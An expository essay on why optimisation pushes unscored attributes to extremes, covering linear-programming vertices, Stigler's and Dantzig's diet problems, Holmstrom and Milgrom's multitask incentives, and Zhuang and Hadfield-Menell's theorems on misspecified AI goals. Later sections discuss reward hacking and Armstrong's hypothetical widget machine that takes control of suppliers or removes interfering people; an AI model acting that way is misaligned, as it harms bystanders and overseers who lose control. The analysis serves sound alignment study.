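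Call the option x. If x isn't a vertex, it is midway between two other feasible options, y and z. The score is linear, so the score of x is the average of the scores of y and z. Neither can score higher than x, so both score the same as x, and the score is constant along the line through the three.

We can now slide along that line until a new constraint becomes binding, meaning that the option is exactly at the constraint's limit. This must happen because the set is bounded. Constraints that were already binding at x stay binding during the slide. Since x is midway between y and z, if y were strictly inside one of these constraints, z would violate it, but z is feasible. So each slide adds at least one binding constraint without lowering the score. There are only finitely many constraints, so the sliding must end, and it can end only at a vertex.

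A linear problem may have no best solution if its feasible region is unbounded. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, points out that a diet model with only minimum requirements has no highest-calorie diet, because the dieter can always eat more.

The theorem also allows ties. If both jobs paid $25 an hour, every way of filling the ten hours would earn $250, including the two vertices and everything between them. *The Simplex Method*, a chapter of university lecture notes, explains that a linear program with a highest score has either one best solution or infinitely many.

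### How many variables end up at a limit

The number of dimensions often dropped out of the formulas in the previous sections, but it matters here. Suppose a linear program has N nonnegative variables that must satisfy m equations. At a vertex, at most m of the variables are above zero.

If an option has more than m variables above zero, we can hold the others at zero and change these together in a way that keeps all m equations true, because there are more unknowns than equations. These variables are all above zero, so we can take a small step in that direction, or the same step backwards, and stay feasible. The option is midway between the two resulting points, so it isn't a vertex.

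With 1,000 variables and 20 equations, at least 980 variables are zero. If the variables also have upper limits, at most 20 can be strictly between their limits.

Most real constraints are inequalities, such as "at least 70 grams of protein". We can turn this one into an equation by adding a variable for the surplus, so that protein minus surplus equals 70. Surpluses count towards the m variables that may be above zero at a vertex, so each surplus above zero leaves room for one fewer of the original variables.

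The count guarantees many variables at their limits only when there are many more variables than constraints. *The Simplex Method* works through an example with two of each. It maximises x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3, with neither variable negative. The best vertex is x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1. There, x₁ is at the top of its feasible range, but x₂ is only a third of the way up its range of 0 to 3. An option can therefore be at a vertex, which mathematicians call an "extreme point", without being extreme on a particular variable.

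### The cheapest adequate diet

The diet problem shows the effect of the count on a real list of options. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, the economist George Stigler (1945) looked for the cheapest way to get enough calories, protein, minerals and vitamins, choosing from 77 foods to meet nine nutritional requirements. He had no method for finding the exact minimum, but by trial and error he found a diet that cost $39.93 a year in 1939 prices.

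Two years later, George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from vertex to vertex. At each vertex, it looks for a variable at zero that would raise the score if it increased. It increases that variable until another one falls to zero, which gives a new vertex, and it stops when no such change would help. Stigler's problem became the method's first large test. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the minimum of $39.69, which was 24 cents below Stigler's answer.

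Google's *El problema de la dieta de Stigler* solves the problem with modern software and gets a cost of $39.66. The last column of the table converts its solution to pounds using the 1939 prices.

| Food | Cost per year | Pounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dried navy beans | $22.28 | 378 |
| Wheat flour | $10.77 | 299 |
| Cabbage | $4.09 | 111 |
| Spinach | $1.83 | 23 |
| Beef liver | $0.69 | 2.6 |

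The other 72 foods are at zero. Calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C are exactly at their minimums. The remaining four requirements have surpluses, with twice the required protein and five times the required iron. Five foods and four surpluses make nine variables above zero, the most that nine constraints allow.

There are about 460 billion ways to choose which nine of the 86 variables (77 foods and nine surpluses) may be above zero, but Google's program solved the problem in 14 steps.

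Neither the score nor the constraints included variety, and the resulting diet is a pound of dried beans a day, most of a pound of flour, and not much else. The score clearly made an unscored dimension extreme. Adding variety by replacing some of the beans with a food outside the five would make the diet more expensive. The simplex method didn't cause the lack of variety, since Stigler's own diet, found without it, also had only five foods, with evaporated milk in place of liver.

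The foods in the cheapest diet depend heavily on the data. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) describes a calculation with the same 77 foods but newer prices, nutrient contents and recommended allowances. The cheapest diet for a man aged 25 to 50 now included rolled oats, milk and peanut butter, none of which were in the 1947 solution.

A small enough problem can have a vertex with no food at zero. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook example, looks for the cheapest side dish that provides enough vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre from carrots, cabbage and a stock of pickled cucumbers that probably can't be sold. The best solution uses all three foods and meets all three requirements exactly. The dish still includes 290 grams of pickled cucumber and, according to the textbook, would probably not pass another inspection.

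### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to use a computer to choose his meals. He kept the nutritional requirements, limited himself to less than 1,500 calories a day, and entered data on more than 500 foods. He didn't care about saving money, and diets leave people hungry, so his new score was the feeling of being full, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water and tried to maximise.

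Dantzig's first solution looked a little odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so every litre counted as about a kilogram of solid food. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

The next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

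Then the program chose two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital after eating that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With that limit, the next menu was almost the same except for two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then put him on a diet of her own, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Simplifying the problem to a single constraint of 1,500 calories shows why the limits worked so poorly. The best diet then gets every calorie from the food with the most dry weight per calorie. If Dantzig caps that food, the diet includes it up to the cap and gets the remaining calories from the next food in the ranking. However many caps he adds, at most one food appears in an amount strictly between zero and its cap. The diet becomes more varied, but only because someone has decided how much of each food is reasonable.

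Salt is the clearest example of an ignored dimension. At roughly two grams of salt per cube, 200 cubes contain about 400 grams. Dantzig's score did not include salt, but salt fit his definition of an ideal filling food because it has weight but no water or calories. This is a coupling, like the one between the number and size of the smiley faces. His doctor hadn't needed a limit because nobody on an ordinary diet came near one, much as ordinary driving hides the omissions in Armstrong's airport example.

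Dantzig told this story about 40 years later, and some of the numbers may be inflated. Real vinegar has around 200 calories per litre, so 500 gallons would fit under 1,500 calories only if his data also listed almost no calories for it. *Optimized Diet* gives the amount as "several liters", about what the calorie limit would allow of real vinegar. Either quantity supports the point about the missing limits.

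### Variables the score truly ignores

Bouillon cubes and their salt both affected the score, but some variables don't. Suppose a program plans the fastest trip to the airport, and the cabin temperature can be anywhere from 10 to 30 degrees without affecting speed, fuel or any constraint except its own range. Then all temperatures in that range score equally well. *APMA 1210 Lecture 5* (2022) gives the extreme case, in which every option has the same score, so every option is optimal.

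The temperature the program returns then depends on how it searches. The simplex method always returns a vertex, so the temperature will be 10 or 30. The method changes a variable from zero only when this would raise the score, and changing the temperature never does. The temperature variable therefore starts at zero and stays there, which puts the cabin at 10 degrees if the programmer recorded temperature as degrees above 10, or at 30 if they recorded it as degrees below 30.

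Interior-point methods, another common family of algorithms, move through the inside of the feasible set. They add a penalty that grows without limit as a variable approaches its bounds. *Backing PDHG into a Corner* (2025) explains that this penalty makes these methods always end in the centre of the set of tied solutions. For the cabin, the centre is 20 degrees.

With 1,000 such features, the simplex method would put all of them at a limit, while an interior-point method would put all of them in the middle. The two trips would be equally fast, and both would be atypical, since a random trip would have its features spread across their ranges. But only the simplex trip would be extreme, because of the method used to find it rather than the score.

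In practice, this software usually returns a corner solution. *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026) describes a procedure called crossover, which can turn any optimal solution into one at a vertex. Rounding errors can make this harder. In *A New Crossover Algorithm for LP Inspired by the Spiral Dynamic of PDHG* (2024), a new version of crossover reached a fully optimal vertex on 95 of 100 problems when the starting solutions were very accurate, but on only 76 when they were less accurate.

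Users seem to want vertex solutions. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) reports that users rarely turn crossover off, even though it can take a large share of the computing time. A vertex solution has most variables at their bounds, which helps with problems that need whole-number answers. It is also easy to store and a good starting point for solving the problem again when the data change slightly.

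So Russell's sentence about unconstrained variables going to extreme values is accurate for much of the software in use, even when those variables don't affect the objective. Anyone who dislikes this can switch to a method that returns the centre without lowering the score, though Dantzig's salt can't be made less extreme without lowering it.

A small change to the score can also break an exact tie. Suppose heating the cabin uses a little power and slows the car by a hundredth of a second per degree. Now the fastest trip has a cabin at exactly 10 degrees, whichever algorithm finds it. When the score is linear and each variable has its own separate range, the optimum depends on the sign of each variable's effect, not its size. *From an Interior Point to a Corner Point* (2021) uses this fact to find corners by slightly changing the weights in the score, so that a large set of tied solutions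 shrinks to a single corner.

In best-of-n selection, a feature with a correlation of 0.1 with the score moved by only about half a standard deviation, even for the best of a million draws. At an exact linear optimum, an equally weak effect can move the feature all the way to its limit. Few features of a real plan have exactly zero effect on its score, so the claim that features end up at their limits is much more plausible for a true optimum than for the best of a sample.

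However, real programs stop early, once a solution's estimated error is below some tolerance, so an effect smaller than the tolerance may never influence the result. Near-ties also make the choice of solution somewhat arbitrary. Smith looked for the diet with the fewest calories that met eight requirements, and reported one of haddock, lettuce, turnip tops and wheat germ with 349.06 calories a day. His second-best diet had 349.28 calories, a difference no dieter would notice, but it replaced the wheat germ with cabbage and increased the lettuce from 40 leaves to 66.

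### Box, ball and budget

The shape of the feasible set also affects what happens to the ignored variables. The table compares three shapes, each with 1,000 variables and a score equal to the first variable.

| Shape | Constraint | First variable at the optimum | The 999 ignored variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each variable is between 0 and 1 | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Ball | The squares add up to at most 1 | 1 | All 0, the middle of their range |
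| Budget | No variable is negative, and they add up to 1 | 1 | All 0, the bottom of their range |

In the box, each variable has its own limits, and raising the first one does not affect the others. Cabin temperature was an example. The optimum includes every possible combination of the ignored variables, so the score gives no reason to expect extreme values for those variables.

In the ball, the sum of the variables' squares is limited, so any ignored variable that isn't zero, whether positive or negative, lowers the maximum value the first variable can have. Selecting for the first variable therefore moves the ignored variables toward zero, the middle of their range, and makes them less extreme than in an unselected option. So a coupling doesn't have to make the ignored variables extreme. A limit on a signal's total power works the same way, because power depends on the sum of the squares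 of the signal's components.

A fixed budget also makes the variables compete, but here zero is the lowest possible value, so every ignored variable ends up at a limit. Money, time and materials often work this way. Yudkowsky's smiley faces, for example, would be made from a fixed supply of matter, and anything else people wanted to make from it would get none.

The budget also shows why the choice of scale matters. If we divided it among the 1,000 variables at random, with all divisions equally likely, each would get 0.1% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1%. An ignored variable that falls to zero therefore moves only about one standard deviation, which is not extreme on that scale, even though zero is the lowest it can go. But together the 999 ignored variables fall from 99.9% of the budget to nothing, so someone who cared about those uses of the money would lose everything.

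These are simple cases in which the score depends on one variable. A more general theorem covers ignored attributes that share resources with several scored ones.

### When the best option leaves the corners

The vertex theorem assumes a linear score, so the last unit of anything is worth as much as the first. Many things have diminishing returns. Suppose a person has ten hours to split between two projects, where x hours on the first produce a value of 3√x and y hours on the second produce 2√y. The first hour on either project is worth much more than the tenth. The best plan is about 6.9 hours on the first project and 3.1 on the second, for a total value of 11.4, compared with 9.5 for spending all ten hours on the first.

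The optimum can stay at a corner even with diminishing returns. If the tenth hour on the first project were still worth more than the first hour on the second, the best plan would be to spend all ten hours on the first. This can't happen with square roots, because the value per hour rises without limit as the time spent on a project approaches zero.

Diminishing returns also don't reserve time for activities the score ignores. Suppose the person could spend some of the ten hours sleeping, and sleep doesn't enter the score. The best plan still puts 6.9 hours into one project and 3.1 into the other, leaving none for sleep. Sleep would get some time only if it were scored or if it made the hours on the projects more productive.

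For diets, diminishing returns are more realistic than a linear score, since people want a fourth cup of bouillon less than the first. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* treats a person's preference for a food as a function of how much of it they eat and how often, then uses nonlinear methods to maximise total preference within a food budget and a set of dietary constraints. The improvement over Stigler's model comes partly from the nonlinear score and partly from including what people like to eat, which Stigler had left out.

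A curved boundary can have a similar effect even when the score is linear. Suppose all 1,000 variables count equally towards the score. In a box, the best option has every variable at the top of its range. In a ball, the best option is still on the boundary, but each variable is only about 3% of the way from the middle of its range to its limit.

Increasing returns have the opposite effect. If the value of each project grew with the square of the hours spent on it, ten hours on one project would be worth 100, while five hours on each of two would be worth only 50 in total. This score is convex, so an option midway between two others never scores higher than the average of their scores. If the midway option has the highest possible score, the other two must have it as well. The proof for linear scores started with the same step.

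Heinz Bauer's theorem covers convex scores. If the score is convex and continuous, and the feasible set is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, then some extreme point has the highest score. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. When the set has flat sides, its extreme points are its corners, so the best option can still be at a corner even though the score is curved. In a ball, every point on the surface is an extreme point, so the theorem implies only that the best option is on the surface.

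Many activities have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. A beginner's first few hours on a project may produce almost nothing, the next few a great deal, and the last few very little because the beginner is tired. A score with such returns is neither linear nor convex over its full range, so the best plan could be at a corner or well inside the feasible set, depending on how much time there is to divide.

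## When does raising a score force ignored attributes down?

In the last section's budget example, every ignored variable fell to zero because its share of the budget could go to the scored variable instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove the same result for a much wider class of problems. In their model, a person gives a robot a goal that leaves out some of the things the person cares about. The goal can be nonlinear, the feasible set can have curved sides, and the robot can use any search method that reaches the highest available score.

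### Why omitted attributes hit bottom

A state of the world, s, has L attributes, and the person wants more of each. A state is feasible when it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C rises strictly with every attribute, so increasing any of them uses up some of a shared allowance. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot's score depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises strictly with each of them.

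Under Theorem 1, any search that settles on a final state ends with every omitted attribute at its lower bound. If one omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the score, then use the freed allowance to improve a scored attribute. That would raise the score, so the state couldn't have been final.

The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds whether or not any distribution has heavy tails. It also works in as few as two dimensions, with one scored attribute and one omitted attribute.

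Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the paper in the Alignment Newsletter as formalising several ideas, including Russell's claim that something people forget to specify "will usually be set to extreme values". But Russell's claim covered any variable the objective leaves out, while the theorem applies only to variables that compete with the scored ones. The theorem assumes this competition by requiring C to rise with every attribute. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a reviewer similarly writes that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work". Cabin temperature, for instance, used nothing the car needed for speed, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

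### How far an attribute can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an attribute at its lower bound isn't necessarily a disaster. If the law guarantees everyone seven hours of sleep, a robot that ignores sleep will leave people with seven hours.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100.

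If no attribute can be negative, the best state for the designers has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the highest possible.

Whether they would have been better off without the system depends on the starting values. If revenue and engagement started at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, the total was 16, and the system lowered it. If revenue and engagement started at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 5 each, the total was 12, and the system raised it.

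Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't give lower bounds for this example. If attributes can be negative, the squares violate the model's requirement that C rise with every attribute, so lowering an attribute doesn't always free some of the allowance. The square of −5 is the same as the square of 5, so pushing well-being below zero uses up allowance just as raising it above zero does. A system that maximised revenue plus engagement would then leave well-being at zero, however low its bound was, and Theorem 1's conclusion would fail.

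One way to repair the constraint is to keep the sign when squaring, so that an attribute at −5 frees 25 units of allowance. Another is to let each point below zero free one unit. The table gives the designers' total utility after the system has maximised revenue plus engagement.

| Lower bound on diversity and well-being | Plain squares | Squares with the sign kept | One unit freed per point below zero |
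|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −5 | 14.1 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| −10 | 14.1 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| −50 | 14.1 | 1.0 | −80 |

The damage depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall and how much the scored attributes gain from their fall. In the third column, the total never drops below zero, because revenue and engagement rise almost as much as diversity and well-being fall. In the last column, each further loss raises the scored attributes by less than the one before, and the total can fall without limit.

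Theorem 2 gives the general condition for unlimited damage. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and give the person at least u is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Compact here means that the set doesn't extend infinitely far in any direction. Then for any u, however low, any score on J attributes and any omitted attribute, the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to u or less if the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

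The proof uses the same trade as before. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest score. If the omitted attribute is above its lower bound in that state, the robot can reduce it slightly to increase a scored attribute. The new state then scores higher than every state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, where the person's utility is below u. A robot whose score approaches the true maximum has to leave the set for the same reason.

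The theorem also works in reverse. If the set isn't compact for some u, there is a score that a robot can maximise while the person's utility keeps returning to at least u. The squares with the sign kept are an example. Starting from zero on everything, a system could raise revenue by 1,000 and lower well-being by 1,000 without using any of the allowance or changing the total. Diminishing returns are one way to rule out such trades, if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses some minimum amount of the allowance.

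Theorem 2 guarantees that a low enough bound exists, but how low the actual bound is depends on the situation. Money for a project can't fall below zero, which limits the loss from ignoring the project. In Armstrong's example of a trip to the airport, the lower bound on survival is that everyone dies, so the loss is finite but still severe.

### Limiting impact and revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the score then values the scored attributes as the person does, any increase in the score raises the person's utility by the same amount. In the recommender example with a starting total of 16, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and the system could raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each. The total would be 19.5, close to the maximum of 20.

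But holding attributes constant has its own side effects. Another NeurIPS reviewer gives the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the score. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The remedy also requires the robot to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The second remedy is to let the person revise the score at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This can't help if the robot destroys a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, because the person would have to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only when doing so benefits the scored ones.

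The person should then score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where a unit of allowance adds the most utility. In the recommender example, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for the other two, so revenue and engagement are the ones to score. The total can rise from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5 and equally sensitive. If the person leaves the score unchanged after that, the total falls to 14.1.

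Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. At each step, the person scores only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. In *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state if utility is concave (no increasing returns) and the feasible set is convex.

Both forms of the second remedy need a person who knows which attributes matter most at each moment, including attributes they may never have thought about. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react and not interfere with the revisions.

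A simpler remedy is to stop the robot midway through its work, when the total is 20. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different model, where a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. They prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. They also write that it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

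### Paying teachers for test scores

Economists had already studied the same problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics thought they would spend less time on things the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

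In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how burdensome the worker finds the work depends only on total effort across all tasks. More effort on one task therefore makes further effort on every other task more burdensome, so a bonus for one task always draws some attention away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that this assumption guarantees the shift.

Rewarding a measured attribute can draw all effort away from an unmeasured one. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how careful the contractor is, and careless work is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that work is divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can simply ask for care. If the contract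 adds even a small bonus for speed, the contractor puts all effort into finishing on time.

Some business practices fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A bonus might lead a manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A franchisee owns that value, so has a reason to protect it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two arrangements could differ for other reasons.

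Another solution is to separate the tasks. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-level thinking, a bonus for basic skills wouldn't take time from higher-level thinking. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a related idea for language models, in which a designer gives copies of one model different goals and combines their outputs. The paper proves that under certain conditions the combined output can be one that no single copy would produce, whatever goal the designer gave it.

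### When one kind of effort helps another

A bonus can also increase effort on a task that it doesn't reward. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes additional effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that additional effort easier. A teacher who prepares a good lesson on tested material may find it easier to lead a creative discussion afterwards, which would make the two tasks complements.

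For example, suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into tested skills and t₂ into untested ones. The teacher gets a bonus of a for each unit of t₁ and personal satisfaction worth 1 for each unit of t₂. The cost of the effort is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + c · t₁ · t₂

where c is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. If neither effort is negative, the teacher does best with

t₂ = (1 − c · a) / (1 − c²)

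The table shows the effort on untested skills for three values of c.

| Bonus for tested skills (a) | Substitutes (c = 0.5) | Independent tasks (c = 0) | Complements (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

As the bonus rises from 0.5 to 2, effort on untested skills can fall to zero, stay the same or rise by 60%, depending only on c. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the school should pay a larger bonus for test scores when the tasks are complements and a smaller one when they are substitutes. So we can't predict that effort on a task will fall just because the score omits it.

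### Is neglect of unscored qualities inevitable?

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI systems in their March 2026 preprint, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, and reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is a structural consequence of optimisation and not a bug that developers can fix.

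The paper starts from five axioms, presented as ones no alignment researcher would deny. The first four are that task quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and the system has limited resources. The fifth, which matters only for systems that use tools, is that the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

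The paper concludes from the first four axioms that a system puts no more effort into an unscored dimension than the ideal allocation would, and usually less. But the proof also relies on assumptions that aren't among the axioms. It assumes that the quality of each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. It also assumes that the system acts as if it were maximising a mixture of the score and the designers' true goal, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the score.

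Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide among four equally important dimensions, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort it gets. The ideal allocation is 25 units each, for a total quality of 20. If the score covers two of the dimensions and λ is one half, the system spends 40 units on each scored dimension and 10 on each unscored one, and total quality falls to 19.0.

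This is the recommender example again, because the squares of the qualities add up to 100. As λ approaches 1, the unscored dimensions approach zero and the total approaches 14.1.

Wang and Huang give a condition under which every dimension gets some effort. Economists call it the Inada condition, and it requires the first bit of effort on each dimension to have an unlimited marginal return, like the square-root returns on the two projects in the last section. The condition is enough here only because λ is less than 1. If λ were 1, the unscored dimensions would get no effort, just as sleep got no hours in that example.

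Their result also compares the system with an ideal allocation, not with what people had before. If the budget grew from 100 to 400 units, the system would spend 40 on each unscored dimension, more than the 25 that was ideal under the smaller budget. Every unscored quality would improve, even though the system would still spend less on it than the new ideal.

The claim is harder to defend when effort is complementary, meaning that effort on scored dimensions also benefits unscored ones. Wang and Huang accept that this may happen, but argue that it reduces the neglect without removing it, as long as the link between the dimensions is imperfect. Whether they are right depends on whether "neglect" refers to effort or to quality.

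Suppose a system writes reports, and its designers care equally about accuracy, coherence and formatting, but the score covers only accuracy and formatting. Reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, while editing slightly improves coherence alone. Let r, e and f be the effort spent on reasoning, editing and formatting. Then accuracy is √r, formatting is √f, and coherence is √r + 0.2√e.

With 100 units of effort, the ideal allocation is about 79 for reasoning, 20 for formatting and 1 for editing, which gives a coherence of 9.1. If the score gives accuracy three times the weight of formatting, and the system optimizes for almost nothing but the score, it puts about 90 units into reasoning, 10 into formatting and almost none into editing. Coherence then rises to 9.5, even though the score ignores it.

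The system neglects editing, and the report's total quality is 22.1, slightly below the ideal of 22.4. The unscored quality hasn't suffered, though. Its link to the score could break under stronger optimisation, for instance if the system found a way to raise its accuracy score without reasoning.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as the number of tools grows, because evaluators cover a shrinking share of the dimensions of quality. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, a system with 10 tools has 55 dimensions and a system with 100 has 5,050. Evaluators who can cover five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions in the first system and only 10% in the second. But Wang and Huang's first result shows only that there is some neglect. It doesn't show that neglect increases as coverage falls.

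The table gives the total quality as a share of the ideal, again with equally important dimensions and square-root returns.

| Tools | Dimensions | Covered by the score | Share of ideal quality if λ is one half | Share of ideal quality if only the score matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 98.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 96.5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 99.5% | 10% |

When λ is one half, the loss grows at first and then shrinks. With a fixed budget, only the relative weights matter, and these are nearly all equal once almost every dimension is unscored. The last column supports Wang and Huang's warning, but it describes a system that gives no weight to the unscored dimensions, and their model excludes such systems. The harm from adding tools therefore depends on both how much of the true goal the system has learned and how much the evaluation covers.

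### Aiming for an ordinary value

If maximising a score takes resources from everything else, a natural alternative is to set an ordinary target. Armstrong considers a machine told to make 15 widgets, where the conventional method makes 10 and an efficient one makes 15. A machine built to make as many widgets as possible might take over the world to do so, but making 15 doesn't seem to require anything unusual.

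Armstrong argues that it still can. Suppose the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Random events such as late deliveries make v vary, so the machine maximises the average score, which is

−Var(v) − (E v − 15)²

Here E v is the average number of widgets and Var(v) is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The efficient method makes the second term zero, so the machine can then improve its score only by lowering the variance. The score is highest when the variance is zero, which is highly unusual for a factory. To get closer to zero, the machine might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could interfere. The same applies to any score with a single peak at 15, because any variation away from the peak lowers the average score.

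The average includes reliability, though the designers may think of it as something the score leaves out. The score does leave out how making production more reliable affects everyone else. Once the machine can make 15 widgets, it has no other way to raise its score with its remaining resources, so it loses nothing by spending them all on control.

That changes if the score includes a penalty for control. Suppose production has a standard deviation of 2 widgets, and the penalty is 0.1 points each time the machine halves it. The first halving reduces the variance from 4 to 1, which adds 3 points before the penalty. The next two add 0.75 and about 0.19. A fourth would add less than 0.05, which is smaller than the penalty, so the machine stops at a standard deviation of 0.25.

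Drastic plans can also fail, and failure increases the variance. Suppose seizing the supply chain would guarantee exactly 15 widgets if it worked and leave the factory with none if it didn't. Failure would lose 225 points, while ordinary production with a standard deviation of 2 loses an average of 4. The plan is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below 1.8%. If the machine has already reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 by keeping spare parts, the chance has to be below about 0.11%.

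A machine of modest ability therefore has a good reason to stick to spare parts. Armstrong's argument is much stronger for a machine that can take control cheaply and almost never fails. Charging that machine for the factory's spending wouldn't necessarily stop it, because the factory's accounts don't include the harm to people who lose control of the supply chain.

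## Can a limited search get near the corners?

The vertex theorem and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describe searches that reach the highest available score, but real searches usually stop before that. How close they get to a corner depends on how they find options. In a high-dimensional feasible set, a search that draws options at random stays near the middle. A directed search, which uses the slope or structure of the score to build better options, can reach a corner in about a thousand steps.

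### Splitting a budget at random

Suppose someone splits a fixed budget at random among D attributes, with all splits equally likely. The score is the share that goes to one attribute, and the search keeps the highest-scoring of n splits.

To see how high the winner scores, consider all the splits that give the scored attribute at least a share x. Each of them amounts to setting x aside and splitting the remaining 1 − x freely. Together they form a copy of the whole feasible set, shrunk by a factor of 1 − x in each of its D − 1 dimensions, so they make up (1 − x)^(D − 1) of all splits. Setting this equal to 1/n gives the share that one split in n reaches:

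x = 1 − n^(−1/(D − 1))

The winner's share is usually close to this. What remains is still a random split among the other attributes.

| Attributes (D) | Average share of each before selection | Scored attribute, best of a million | Each other attribute, best of a million | Draws needed to give the scored attribute half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 78.5% | 2.4% | 512 |
| 100 | 1% | 13% | 0.88% | 6 × 10²⁹ |
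| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.099% | 5 × 10³⁰⁰ |

With ten attributes, choosing the best of a million draws reduces the ignored attributes by about three-quarters. The reduction is about an eighth with 100 attributes and almost nothing with 1,000. At the true optimum, the ignored attributes are zero in every row of the table. So in a search that samples, each ignored attribute is reduced less as the number of dimensions grows, contrary to what one would expect from the AI safety argument.

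A directed search can reach a corner. Starting from an equal split among 100 attributes, it can move 0.1% of the budget at a time to the scored attribute. After 120 moves, that attribute has as large a share as in the best of a million random splits, and after 990, every other attribute is at zero.

If this search stops after 120 moves, the state of the ignored attributes depends on where it took the money from. If it took equally from all 99, each has lost about 12% of its share. If it emptied one attribute before starting on the next, 12 attributes are at zero and the other 87 still have their full 1%. Both splits have the same score, so a limited directed search may or may not push individual attributes to their limits.

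### A cube with 1,000 coordinates

In the second example, an option has 1,000 independent coordinates, each equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the score is their sum. The highest possible score is 1,000, at the corner where every coordinate is 1. The score includes every coordinate, so this example only tests how near each kind of search gets to a corner.

Random options have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 18.3. The best of a million scores 89, about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Its average coordinate is therefore 0.089, less than a tenth of the way from the middle to the limit. About 13 of its coordinates are in the top 1% of their range and 8 are in the bottom 1%, compared with 10 and 10 for an unselected option. Reaching even a score of 500 would take more than 10¹⁷⁷ draws.

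A directed search can reach the corner using only the score of each option it tries. It sets one coordinate to 1, keeps the change if the score rises, and moves on to the next. After 1,000 changes it is at the corner.

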